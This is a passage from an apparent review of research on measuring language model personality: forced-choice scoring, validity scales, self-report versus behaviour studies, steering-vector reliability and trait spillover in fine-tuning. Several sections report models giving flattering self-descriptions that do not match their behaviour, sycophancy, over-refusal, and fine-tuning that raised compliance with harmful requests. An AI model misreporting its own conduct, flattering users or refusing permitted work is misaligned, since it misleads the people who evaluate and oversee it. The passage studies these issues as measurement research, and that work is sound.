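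The difficulty is in the scoring. The simplest method gives a trait one point whenever the respondent chooses its statement. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* explains that each pair then adds exactly one point, so everyone gets the same total. With 30 pairs and five traits, every respondent averages six points per trait.

Suppose model A's true agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion are 5, 4 and 3, and model B's are 3, 2 and 1. The traits are in the same order in both models, so the models make the same choices and get the same scores, although A is higher on every trait. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, rank traits within one respondent but can't be used to compare respondents.

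Ipsative scores also distort the correlations needed for a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Since the total is fixed, a higher score on one trait requires a lower score on another. If five traits have equal variances, their scores must correlate −0.25 on average, whatever the real relationships between them. Strongly related traits could then appear well separated.

### Recovering comparable scores

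Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, try to recover comparable scores from the same choices. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, set out the standard version. Each statement i has a hidden utility for the respondent, which measures its appeal as a self-description:

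tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢη_a + εᵢ

Here μᵢ is the statement's average appeal, η_a is the respondent's level of trait a, λᵢ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and εᵢ is random error. The respondent chooses statement i over statement k, which measures trait b, when the difference between their utilities is positive:

tᵢ − t_k = (μᵢ − μ_k) + λᵢη_a − λ_kη_b + (εᵢ − ε_k)

A pull towards desirable statements adds about the same amount to both utilities in a matched pair, so it drops out of the difference. If ψᵢ² and ψ_k² are the error variances, the probability of choosing statement i is

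P = Φ[(μᵢ − μ_k + λᵢη_a − λ_kη_b) / √(ψᵢ² + ψ_k²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Software finds the trait levels that best explain all the choices together. Okada and colleagues used a graded version, with seven answers from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

The keying determines whether this recovers absolute levels. If both statements are forward-keyed and equally strong, the choice depends on η_a − η_b, and models A and B above still look identical. If one statement is reverse-keyed, its λ is negative and the choice depends on η_a + η_b, which for agreeableness and conscientiousness is 9 for A and 5 for B. The software can calculate both traits from the sum and the difference.

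The pairs that reveal absolute levels are also the easiest to fake, because the flattering choice is obvious in a pair like "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties". Schulte and colleagues therefore consider equally keyed pairs necessary for resistance to faking. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, also conclude that mixing the keying within a block defeats the purpose of the format. But Schulte and colleagues' simulations show that scores from equally keyed pairs stay partly ipsative even with 30 traits. They also cite an earlier simulation in which questionnaires with five or fewer traits, which would include Big Five questionnaires, were too imprecise under all realistic conditions, especially when the items in each block had the same keying.

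### Nine models and 50 personas

Okada and colleagues tested the format on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They generated 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and described each in five sentences, one per trait, using words such as "very" or "a bit" to show the level. Each model answered as each persona under both instructions. It either rated 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale or compared the same statements in 30 pairs. An optimisation program chose the pairs, and the two statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on the nine-point scale.

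All 45 shifts (nine models by five traits) were significant and in the desirable direction with rating scales, but only four were significant with matched pairs. Matched pairs also weakened the correlation between the estimated and intended profiles, although it stayed at 0.50 or above for most models.

A shift here can be too small to be significant but too large to be negligible. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift has to reach a d of about 0.5 to be significant, but Okada and colleagues regard only shifts up to 0.2 as negligible. They report that some models still had shifts large enough to matter.

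The keying raises a more serious doubt, because it makes the pairs least able to detect a rise in all five desirable traits, which is what the rating scales showed for every model. The program required at least 40% of the pairs to have mixed keying, and exactly 12 of the 30 do. But all 12 involve neuroticism, whose desirable end is the low one. If we relabel neuroticism as emotional stability, all 30 pairs are equally keyed. An equal rise in all five desirable traits then changes the two utilities in a pair by nearly the same amount, so the estimated profile hardly moves.

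The format therefore seems to block this kind of faking, but it would also hide a real difference of the same kind, such as one model being better than another on all five traits. The recovery test doesn't show whether the pairs measure absolute levels. Okada and colleagues drew the personas' profiles using correlations typical of people, in which desirable traits tend to go together. With those correlations, a questionnaire that perfectly measured each trait relative to the persona's own average, but not the average itself, would still correlate 0.74 with every intended trait score.

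The desirability ratings came from language models too. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the nine models tested, rated every statement 30 times. Their ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated 0.95 with human ratings, which is reassuring, though adjectives are simpler than statements. Desirability also depends on the situation. "Pay attention to details" and "Enjoy thinking about things" have similar ratings for adults in general, but an applicant for an accounting job would have good reason to choose the first. Popa and colleagues' results suggest that models respond to such situational cues.

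The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the matched-pair format, because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices when paired. Having half as many answers may explain some of the loss in recovery, and a longer paired questionnaire might reduce that loss.

Finally, Okada and colleagues assigned every persona so that they could check the scores against a known profile, which a model's default character doesn't provide. When a model is given a description of an anxious, careless person and answers as one, this shows that the questionnaire can recover an instruction. The results leave open whether matched pairs would measure a model's default character more accurately than rating scales do.

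### Validity scales

Clinical psychologists often try to detect distorted answers instead of preventing them. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false test of mental health and personality, contains validity scales for this purpose. The L scale detects claims of uncommon virtue, and the K scale detects defensiveness. Other scales detect exaggerated problems, contradictory answers, or a habit of answering "true" or "false" regardless of the item. Clinicians check these scales first and do not interpret the rest of the profile if the distortion is too great.

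Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave the second edition of the MMPI to language models. They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and found that models with very inconsistent answers had unreliable scores on the other scales. Chat training seemed to increase defensiveness in one pair of models. LLaMA-2 7B scored 54 on the L scale and 51 on the K scale, while its chat version scored 67 and 64.

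These scores compare each model with other models, since Vasiliuk and colleagues set the average across 41 models to 50 and the standard deviation to 10. If most models give flattering answers, a model that does the same can still score about 50. The K scale may also measure something broader than defensiveness, because it correlated 0.74 and 0.81 with the length of models' replies on two reasoning benchmarks.

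Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted the clinical scales to a different kind of self-report, a model's confidence in its own answers. Twenty models answered questions with known answers and, after each question, chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer and whether to bet that it was correct.

| Scale | What it detects in clinical tests | What Cacioli measured |
|---|---|---|
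| L | Claims of uncommon virtue | Share of wrong answers kept |
| K | Defensiveness | Share of wrong answers bet on |
| F | Exaggerated problems | Share withdrawn on questions where at least 85% of models kept their answers |
| Fp | Exaggerated problems | Share of correct answers withdrawn |
| RBS | Exaggerated problems | Withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones |
| TRIN | Fixed answering | Share of the more common response, keep or withdraw |

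The first version of the study, from April 2026, classified four models as invalid. Its most striking finding was that DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw correct answers and keep wrong ones. Cacioli (2026) retracted that finding in November in *Screen Before You Interpret*. R1 had declined to answer 71 questions in one part of the test, and the software had recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model kept and bet on, which made R1 look overconfident.

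The corrected analysis used 452 questions with two possible answers and classified one model as invalid, four as indeterminate and 15 as valid. R1 was still invalid, but now because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like confidence regardless of accuracy, but Cacioli calculates that a firm classification requires at least 35 errors.

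The verdicts were not very stable. When Cacioli repeated the analysis on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. The verdicts also depended on the answer format. R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not pass with keep-or-withdraw choices, but their confidence ratings from 0 to 100 distinguished correct from wrong answers well on another test. Three Gemma models showed the reverse pattern. Cacioli also set several of the rules using the same data, so the verdicts still need testing on new data.

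This method doesn't apply directly to personality questionnaires because its L scale requires wrong answers, and an item such as "I worry about things" has no correct answer. A model could also report its confidence accurately and still describe itself too favourably.

Researchers also can't tell from a flag what the undistorted score would have been. Suppose two models both score 2 for neuroticism and are flagged for the same high K score. If they answered accurately, one would score 3 and the other would still score 2. Clinicians do use K to correct other MMPI scales, as Vasiliuk and colleagues note, but a correction that added 1 point for this level of K would fix the first model's score and make the second's wrong. To choose the size of the correction, researchers would need a group of models whose neuroticism they already knew from another source.

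## Do a model's self-descriptions agree with its behaviour?

The most obvious way to check a model's questionnaire answers is to compare them with its behaviour. If models that describe themselves as cautious also answer users cautiously, the two measures have convergent validity.

### Big Five scores and behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models, which had completed only pretraining, and to instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their scores also varied less between prompts and repeated runs: 40% less for the Big Five and 45% less for self-regulation.

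*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 67 pairs of open-weight models. Post-training raised scores on a scale measuring a warm, absorbed self-portrait in 62 of the pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another scale covers distress, loss of control and personal flaws. In a separate group of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest scores on that scale endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves but at 0.47 when answering as a typical person, so they could readily produce such answers.

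Training could change self-descriptions in this way without changing behaviour to match. Han and colleagues tested the match in 12 instruction-tuned models, using tasks from human psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.
- For social bias, it matches names typical of different groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.
- For honesty, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. Half of the questions contain invented names.
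- For sycophancy, it gives its view on a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Across the five outcomes (the honesty task gave two), about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone should make only about 5% significant, so the self-reports may have had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, so human psychology was little better than chance at predicting the direction. Instructing a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy.

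These results may reflect the limits of the Big Five as much as those of language models. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by the same group, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review of human studies that found correlations of about 0 to 0.20 between self-report and behavioural measures of the same quality. Risk-taking is especially difficult to measure. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), people's scores on different risk questionnaires agree, but their results on risk tasks agree only weakly with the questionnaires or with other risk tasks.

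### A questionnaire about assistant behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by asking about things that language models do. Its questionnaire has 300 items on 12 themes, including over-refusal, hedging, sycophantic agreement and unrequested detail. Of the items, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", and about half of these are reverse-keyed. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

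A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five scales, which together use 100 of them:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: originality and willingness to express opinions
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

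The scales did very well on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each scale, and the two halves of the runs gave nearly the same five factors. These results show only that the models described themselves consistently.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts, four for each scale. One guardedness prompt is a request for a realistic thriller scene in which a character obtains a fake driving licence. In one deference prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. People and judges used the same five statements, such as "The AI held back from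 fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness.

The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column is an estimate of how well the human ratings would agree with a second set of human ratings.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
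| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The models' self-reports barely correlated with people's ratings of them. The mean correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), and even the upper end of that interval is below the average of 0.30 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings in Campbell and Fiske's data on trainee psychologists. The mean correlation between people's and judges' ratings was 0.51, but this is a less demanding comparison because both groups rated answers to the same prompts using the same statements. It still shows that the models differed in ways outside observers could detect.

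Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap between those ratings and the models' self-reports. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, with a reliability of 0.62. Even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with those ratings at no more than √0.62, or 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

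Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum that the noisy ratings allow, although the confidence interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.70). Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It was more closely related to how many times the model offered further help (0.35), so models may describe their habit of adding extras more accurately than the length of their responses.

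The two kinds of questionnaire item did not agree with each other either. Contreras compared the models' scores on the rated statements with their scores on the scenarios for the same themes and found an average correlation of −0.07. A tendency to agree with every statement is unlikely to explain this, because about half of the statements on each theme were reverse-keyed. The scenario scores may have been imprecise, because each theme had only five scenarios. Still, a researcher who ranked models by caution could get unrelated rankings from the two formats of self-report.

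### What the five scales contain

Some of the scales may measure something other than what their names suggest, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean that models describe themselves wrongly. Only six of the 16 guardedness items concern refusing requests or treating them as risky. Most of the others describe an impersonal manner, such as being "functional rather than personable". One item gives models a higher guardedness score for avoiding unnecessary qualifications, although that would normally count as less hedging. The human raters judged the narrower question of whether the model held back. The guardedness result is therefore weaker evidence about refusal than the scale's name implies.

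The scales may also still reflect acquiescence, although the original items had balanced keying. The factor analysis regrouped the items, and the final key scores all items in a scale in the same direction. Agreeing with an item lowers the score on the responsiveness and deference scales and raises it on the other three. Some responsiveness items nearly contradict each other. For example, a model lowers its score by agreeing that it treats instructions "as a starting point" and also by agreeing that it follows them "exactly as stated". The responsiveness scale may therefore largely measure how readily a model disagrees. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, which means that its average agreement with the scale's 29 items was 4.51 out of 5.

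Self-reported deference has a similar problem with flattering answers. A model scores low on deference by agreeing with 26 statements, most of which make it look good, such as that it re-examines the evidence when a user challenges it. All 25 models had an average agreement above 4 out of 5, which left little room for their scores to differ.

Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the scales' consistency, but treats only boldness and verbosity as keyed in one direction. A cleaner test of refusal would use the 20 original statements on that theme, which have balanced keying, and compare the models' answers with human ratings of refusal. The study is good evidence that a reliable questionnaire about assistant behaviour can fail to predict that behaviour. It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the models' self-descriptions and how much from the scales.

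### What judge models share with self-reports

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have considered this scale a success.

Contreras asked whether a single trait could produce all three correlations for responsiveness. Suppose that one trait accounts for everything the measures have in common, and that it correlates s with self-report, h with human ratings and j with judge ratings, none of them negative. Then

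r(self-report, people) = sh

r(self-report, judges) = sj

r(people, judges) = hj

Multiplying the last two correlations gives sh × j². Since j² cannot be greater than 1, the product cannot be greater than sh, so

r(self-report, people) ≥ r(self-report, judges) × r(people, judges)

For responsiveness, the right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.32 using the unrounded values, and the left-hand side is 0.18, so j² would have to be about 1.7, which is impossible. If these figures are taken at face value, the judges and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack, as in the earlier example of two methods with a common bias.

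But these figures are unreliable because they come from only 25 models. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall of 0.14 runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to a surplus of 0.07, so a single trait could still explain the results. If the estimates stayed the same, the study would need nearly 60 models for the interval to exclude zero, and more if many came from the same developers. An earlier version of the study rejected the single-trait explanation, but that result disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in the scoring of the scales.

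A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gives p = 0.042, which is also weak evidence. Contreras tested this difference on the scale where it stood out, and five independent scales with no real differences would produce at least one p-value that small 19% of the time. The human ratings are also noisy. If people and judges were rating exactly the same quality, and only the human ratings contained noise, self-reports should correlate with the human ratings at about 0.53 × √0.47 = 0.36. That value is within the confidence interval around 0.18, which runs from −0.21 to 0.46.

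The correlation between self-report and judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the shared component, if it is real, isn't simply a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Length did affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras suggests that the judges' ratings and the self-reports may both reflect a standard, learned in training, of how a helpful assistant sounds.

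General ability is another possible explanation. The three Claude models had the highest self-reported responsiveness, and two smaller models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4, had the lowest. More capable models may agree less often with contradictory statements and also write answers that better fit the user's situation. The judges would then be detecting a real difference, which people might have missed because they rated far fewer responses.

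### Counting refusal phrases

Contreras also tried to measure behaviour without raters, by counting words and phrases in the responses. The list for refusal included "I can't", "I'm unable" and "I must decline", along with advice to consult a doctor or lawyer and mentions of crisis lines. People tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, the opposite of what would be expected if the list worked. The correlation was −0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to −0.12. The correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.05.

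The prompts help explain this, because they called for degrees of caution and few gave a model reason to refuse outright. One was a question about how magic mushrooms might help with depression and what the risks are. If a model explains both in detail and then recommends seeing a doctor, it has fully engaged with the question, but the recommendation is counted as a refusal. The reply "Sorry, I'd rather not discuss that" is a refusal but contains none of the listed phrases. Longer answers also have more room for such phrases, and Contreras did not adjust the counts for length.

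Relying on the phrase list without checking it could have reversed the study's conclusion about guardedness. Self-reported guardedness correlated 0.39 with the phrase count but −0.14 with human ratings. A researcher with only the first figure might have presented it as promising evidence that models know how often they refuse. Contreras discarded the phrase count, so whether self-reports match objectively measured refusal remains an open question.

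Word lists may work better on plainly harmful requests, which many models decline in stock phrases. They are least reliable for partial refusals and cautious advice, the responses most likely to remain in a persona-vector dataset after filtering. Before using a list on these responses, a researcher should compare its results with human ratings of the same kind of response, and should count refusals separately from caveats and referrals.

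### Did the prompts give the traits a chance to appear?

A defender of self-reports could reply that the behavioural test gave models too little reason to be cautious. Contreras averaged each model's guardedness ratings over all 20 prompts, including one about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, where a cautious model has no reason to show caution.

Using only the four prompts written for guardedness raises its correlation with self-report from −0.14 to 0.35, and all four prompts point in the same direction. This supports the reply, but the estimate is based on a median of seven ratings per model and has a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.62. The same restriction lowers the correlation for responsiveness from 0.18 to −0.42, the opposite of what the reply predicts, and the mean correlation over the five scales falls to 0.01. Neither result is significant after correction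 for the number of tests.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave each trait a much better chance to appear. They reworded questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. From each one they generated scenarios in which one course of action fits the statement and the other goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained. The researchers told the models to recommend a single action so that hedging would not obscure a preference.

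Taubenfeld and colleagues found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models. All the models rated their impulsiveness below 4 out of 7, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That comparison is imperfect, because a rating below 4 need not mean recommending the impulsive action less than half the time. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, and their self-reports often failed to predict which of them would show more of a trait. The study used only scenarios on which people were divided, so an obviously correct answer can't explain the mismatch. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, since repeated answers from one model usually recommended the same action.

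Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the task itself rather than about broad traits. For the card game, for example, they asked whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully. They then ran the task either in the same conversation or in a separate one. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
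|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour on the first three tasks, even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07. Specific questions predicted behaviour better, but for sycophancy they did so only when the model's earlier answers were still in its context, probably because those answers influenced its behaviour. Sycophantic behaviour was also uncorrelated between the two conversations (−0.02), so a questionnaire had no stable difference to predict. On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes was associated with more stereotyped answers.

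These correlations come from about 54 settings of each model, with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, so they don't show whether a questionnaire can distinguish one model from another.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, used longer tasks, which give habits more chances to appear. They observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user and classified 23 habits, such as whether a model asks clarifying questions or states its assumptions. The models' self-reports matched their most common behaviour on roughly half of the habits. This result looks better than Contreras's, but the test is easier, because a model that described what assistants usually do would match on every habit that most assistants share, even if it had no information about how it differs from the others.

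## Does a trait look the same when it is elicited in another way?

Self-reports and rated behaviour are two ways of measuring a trait that a model already has. Researchers can also vary how they bring the trait out. They can ask for a multiple-choice answer or a paragraph, describe the trait or give examples of it, and prompt the model or retrain it. If the result changes with the procedure, it probably reflects the procedure as well as the trait.

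### Answer format

Multiple-choice questions allow the simplest check. If the corrigible answer usually began with "Yes", as in the earlier example, a corrigibility vector would include a tendency to say yes. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried to prevent this by balancing their data. They used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. In each dataset, the answer that showed the trait was A as often as B. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it was "Yes" as often as "No".

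Tan and colleagues then measured how strongly each vector steered the model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. They subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the trait-showing answer, and defined steerability as the slope of this difference as the steering strength rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

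The slopes still depended on the answer format. Vectors generally steered better when the trait-showing answer was "Yes". The effect of answer position varied, with steering working better towards B in one corrigibility dataset and towards A in a self-awareness dataset. Tan and colleagues call this dependence on format steerability bias. It explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in many others most of the variation remained unexplained. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

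Balancing didn't solve the problem because it removes a bias only from the average, while steering acts on one answer at a time. Suppose a vector has a slope of 3 when the trait-showing answer is "Yes" and 1 when it is "No". The vector then combines a push of 2 towards the trait with a push of 1 towards "Yes". A balanced test gives an average of 2, the correct value for the trait. If the push towards "Yes" were 3, the average would still be 2, but steering would push away from the trait on every question where "No" shows it.

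A push towards "Yes" can also remain in a vector built from balanced data. Half of the pairs add the shift from "No" to "Yes" and half subtract it, so the shifts cancel only if they are equally large. If the shift is 1.0 in one half and 0.6 in the other, 0.2 remains in the vector. Even without a remainder, the model's later layers may respond to the vector more strongly in one format than in the other. Tan and colleagues point out that correcting the model's general preference for "Yes" doesn't help. The correction changes the margin by the same amount at every steering strength, so the slope stays the same.

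How well steering worked depended more on the questions than on the model. Datasets that produced effective steering vectors in Llama tended to do so in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). The vectors still worked fairly well when instructions were added to the prompt, although less reliably in Qwen than in Llama. Vectors extracted with and without the added instructions were less alike when those instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more.

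### Prompt types

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this dependence on the prompt more systematically. They varied whether the training prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Seven combinations were usable, because a prompt with none of the three would be the same for showing the trait as for avoiding it. For each combination and each of 36 datasets, they built a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, using the same prompt format for every test.

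Steering with vectors from each of the seven prompt types increased the trait on average, but had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions. No prompt type was clearly best, but vectors from different types for the same trait often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error can't explain this, since vectors from different large samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99.

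In the first author's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), vectors from similar prompts were more alike, and vectors differed most between prompts that included the answer and prompts that did not. Researchers record the activations just after the model reads the answer in the first case, and just before it produces one in the second. Some of the disagreement between vectors therefore comes from this difference in position and has little to do with the trait.

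Datasets that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and the prompt type that used only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Two vectors for a trait can therefore have the same average effect but work on different questions.

Braun and colleagues could partly predict which steering vectors would work. In datasets where the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and less often produced the opposite of the intended change.

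The thesis also compares the lengths of the differences with the length of their mean, which roughly indicates how similar the differences were. If many differences have equal length and an average cosine of c with one another, their mean is √c times as long as each one. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the mean, which implies a c of about 0.25. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which implies a c of about 0.06 or less. Even in the most steerable datasets, two questions about the same trait gave directions that were only weakly similar.

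However, strong agreement between pairs does not prove that they share the trait. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more, so ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but these vectors did not steer better. The differences probably agreed more because a repeated instruction adds the same difference to every pair. The persona-vector pipeline also relies on instructions, so its response pairs may agree for the same reason.

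### Different directions with similar effects

Vectors that point in different directions may still have the same effect, because some changes to the activations hardly affect the model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express this with a linear approximation. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in the output. If v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

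J(v + v₀) = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore steer the model identically, so no behavioural test can show which one represents the trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for five traits in two models using both the difference of means and the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

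The lowest cosine, −0.54 for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, needs caution. The two vectors point in largely opposite directions, so their effects may be similar only because both are weak. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the software could equally well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. The algebraic argument doesn't depend on this example. Two vectors with a low cosine may still track the same trait, and even if their effects are similar, one or both may include refusal or hedging.

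### Prompting, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The largest comparison of elicitation techniques is by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to increase each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, narcissism, agreeableness and compliance with harmful requests, using four techniques:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
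- eight examples of the trait placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 responses that show the trait
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that a judge scores highly for the trait

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every technique was used on every model. For example, the base version has no system prompt.

After eliciting one trait, Hunter and colleagues measured all 24. They call the effect on the other traits spillover. For an elicited trait A and another trait B,

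S(A → B) = score for B after eliciting A − score for B before

The scores are based on a judge model's 0–100 ratings. Hunter and colleagues stretched the ends of this scale, so that a change from 95 to 99 counts for more than one from 50 to 54, and standardised the result for each trait. They excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait barely changed. In the remaining runs, the average spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the target trait.

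If spillover depended only on how a model's traits are related, every technique should produce the same pattern. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and the spillover from fine-tuning, over all pairs of different traits.

| Predictor of fine-tuning spillover | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models for the same trait | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, same trait, base Qwen model | 0.67 |
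| System prompt, same trait and model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, same trait and model | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Examples in the prompt, same trait, tuned Qwen model | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning a different model was thus a better guide to the spillover from fine-tuning than prompting the same model. This suggests that the technique matters, but the text differed too. All the models were fine-tuned on the same 50 responses for a trait, and the system prompts did not contain those responses. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that such responses never show only one trait. If the responses for "cooperation" were also unusually compliant, every model would learn both traits, and the spillover would match for that reason.

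The two figures for examples in the prompt are harder to explain. Post-training may have given Qwen3.5-9B a default character that a few examples can't easily change. Six of its 24 runs with examples in the prompt failed, compared with two for the base version. Alternatively, fine-tuning may change a tuned model in ways unrelated to the examples.

### Drift

The second explanation has some support. Hunter and colleagues define drift as the average change in a trait when they fine-tune a model for other traits. Drift does not account for which trait the training targeted, yet it predicted spillover as well as a system prompt for the correct trait did (both correlations were 0.58).

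In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model more likely to claim to be sentient, less likely to refuse harmful requests and less caring towards the user. These changes brought it closer to its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and tuned models. The correlation was 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything may undo part of post-training.

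To test this, they fine-tuned three copies of each model on similar datasets that targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the traits shifted about half as much as in typical spillover. Across all three models, the shifts correlated with drift at 0.46. So part of the drift comes from fine-tuning itself, and the rest may come from features that the trait datasets share.

Drift can make two traits look related when they are not. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standardised units, averaged over the three models. Much of this increase may have nothing to do with cooperation, because in Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for the average trait raised compliance by 0.56 units. A change in refusal can therefore distort the results of a fine-tuning experiment even when nobody measures refusal or mentions it in the training data.

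The model that writes the training text can also affect the traits of the model trained on it. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary responses from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the text, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

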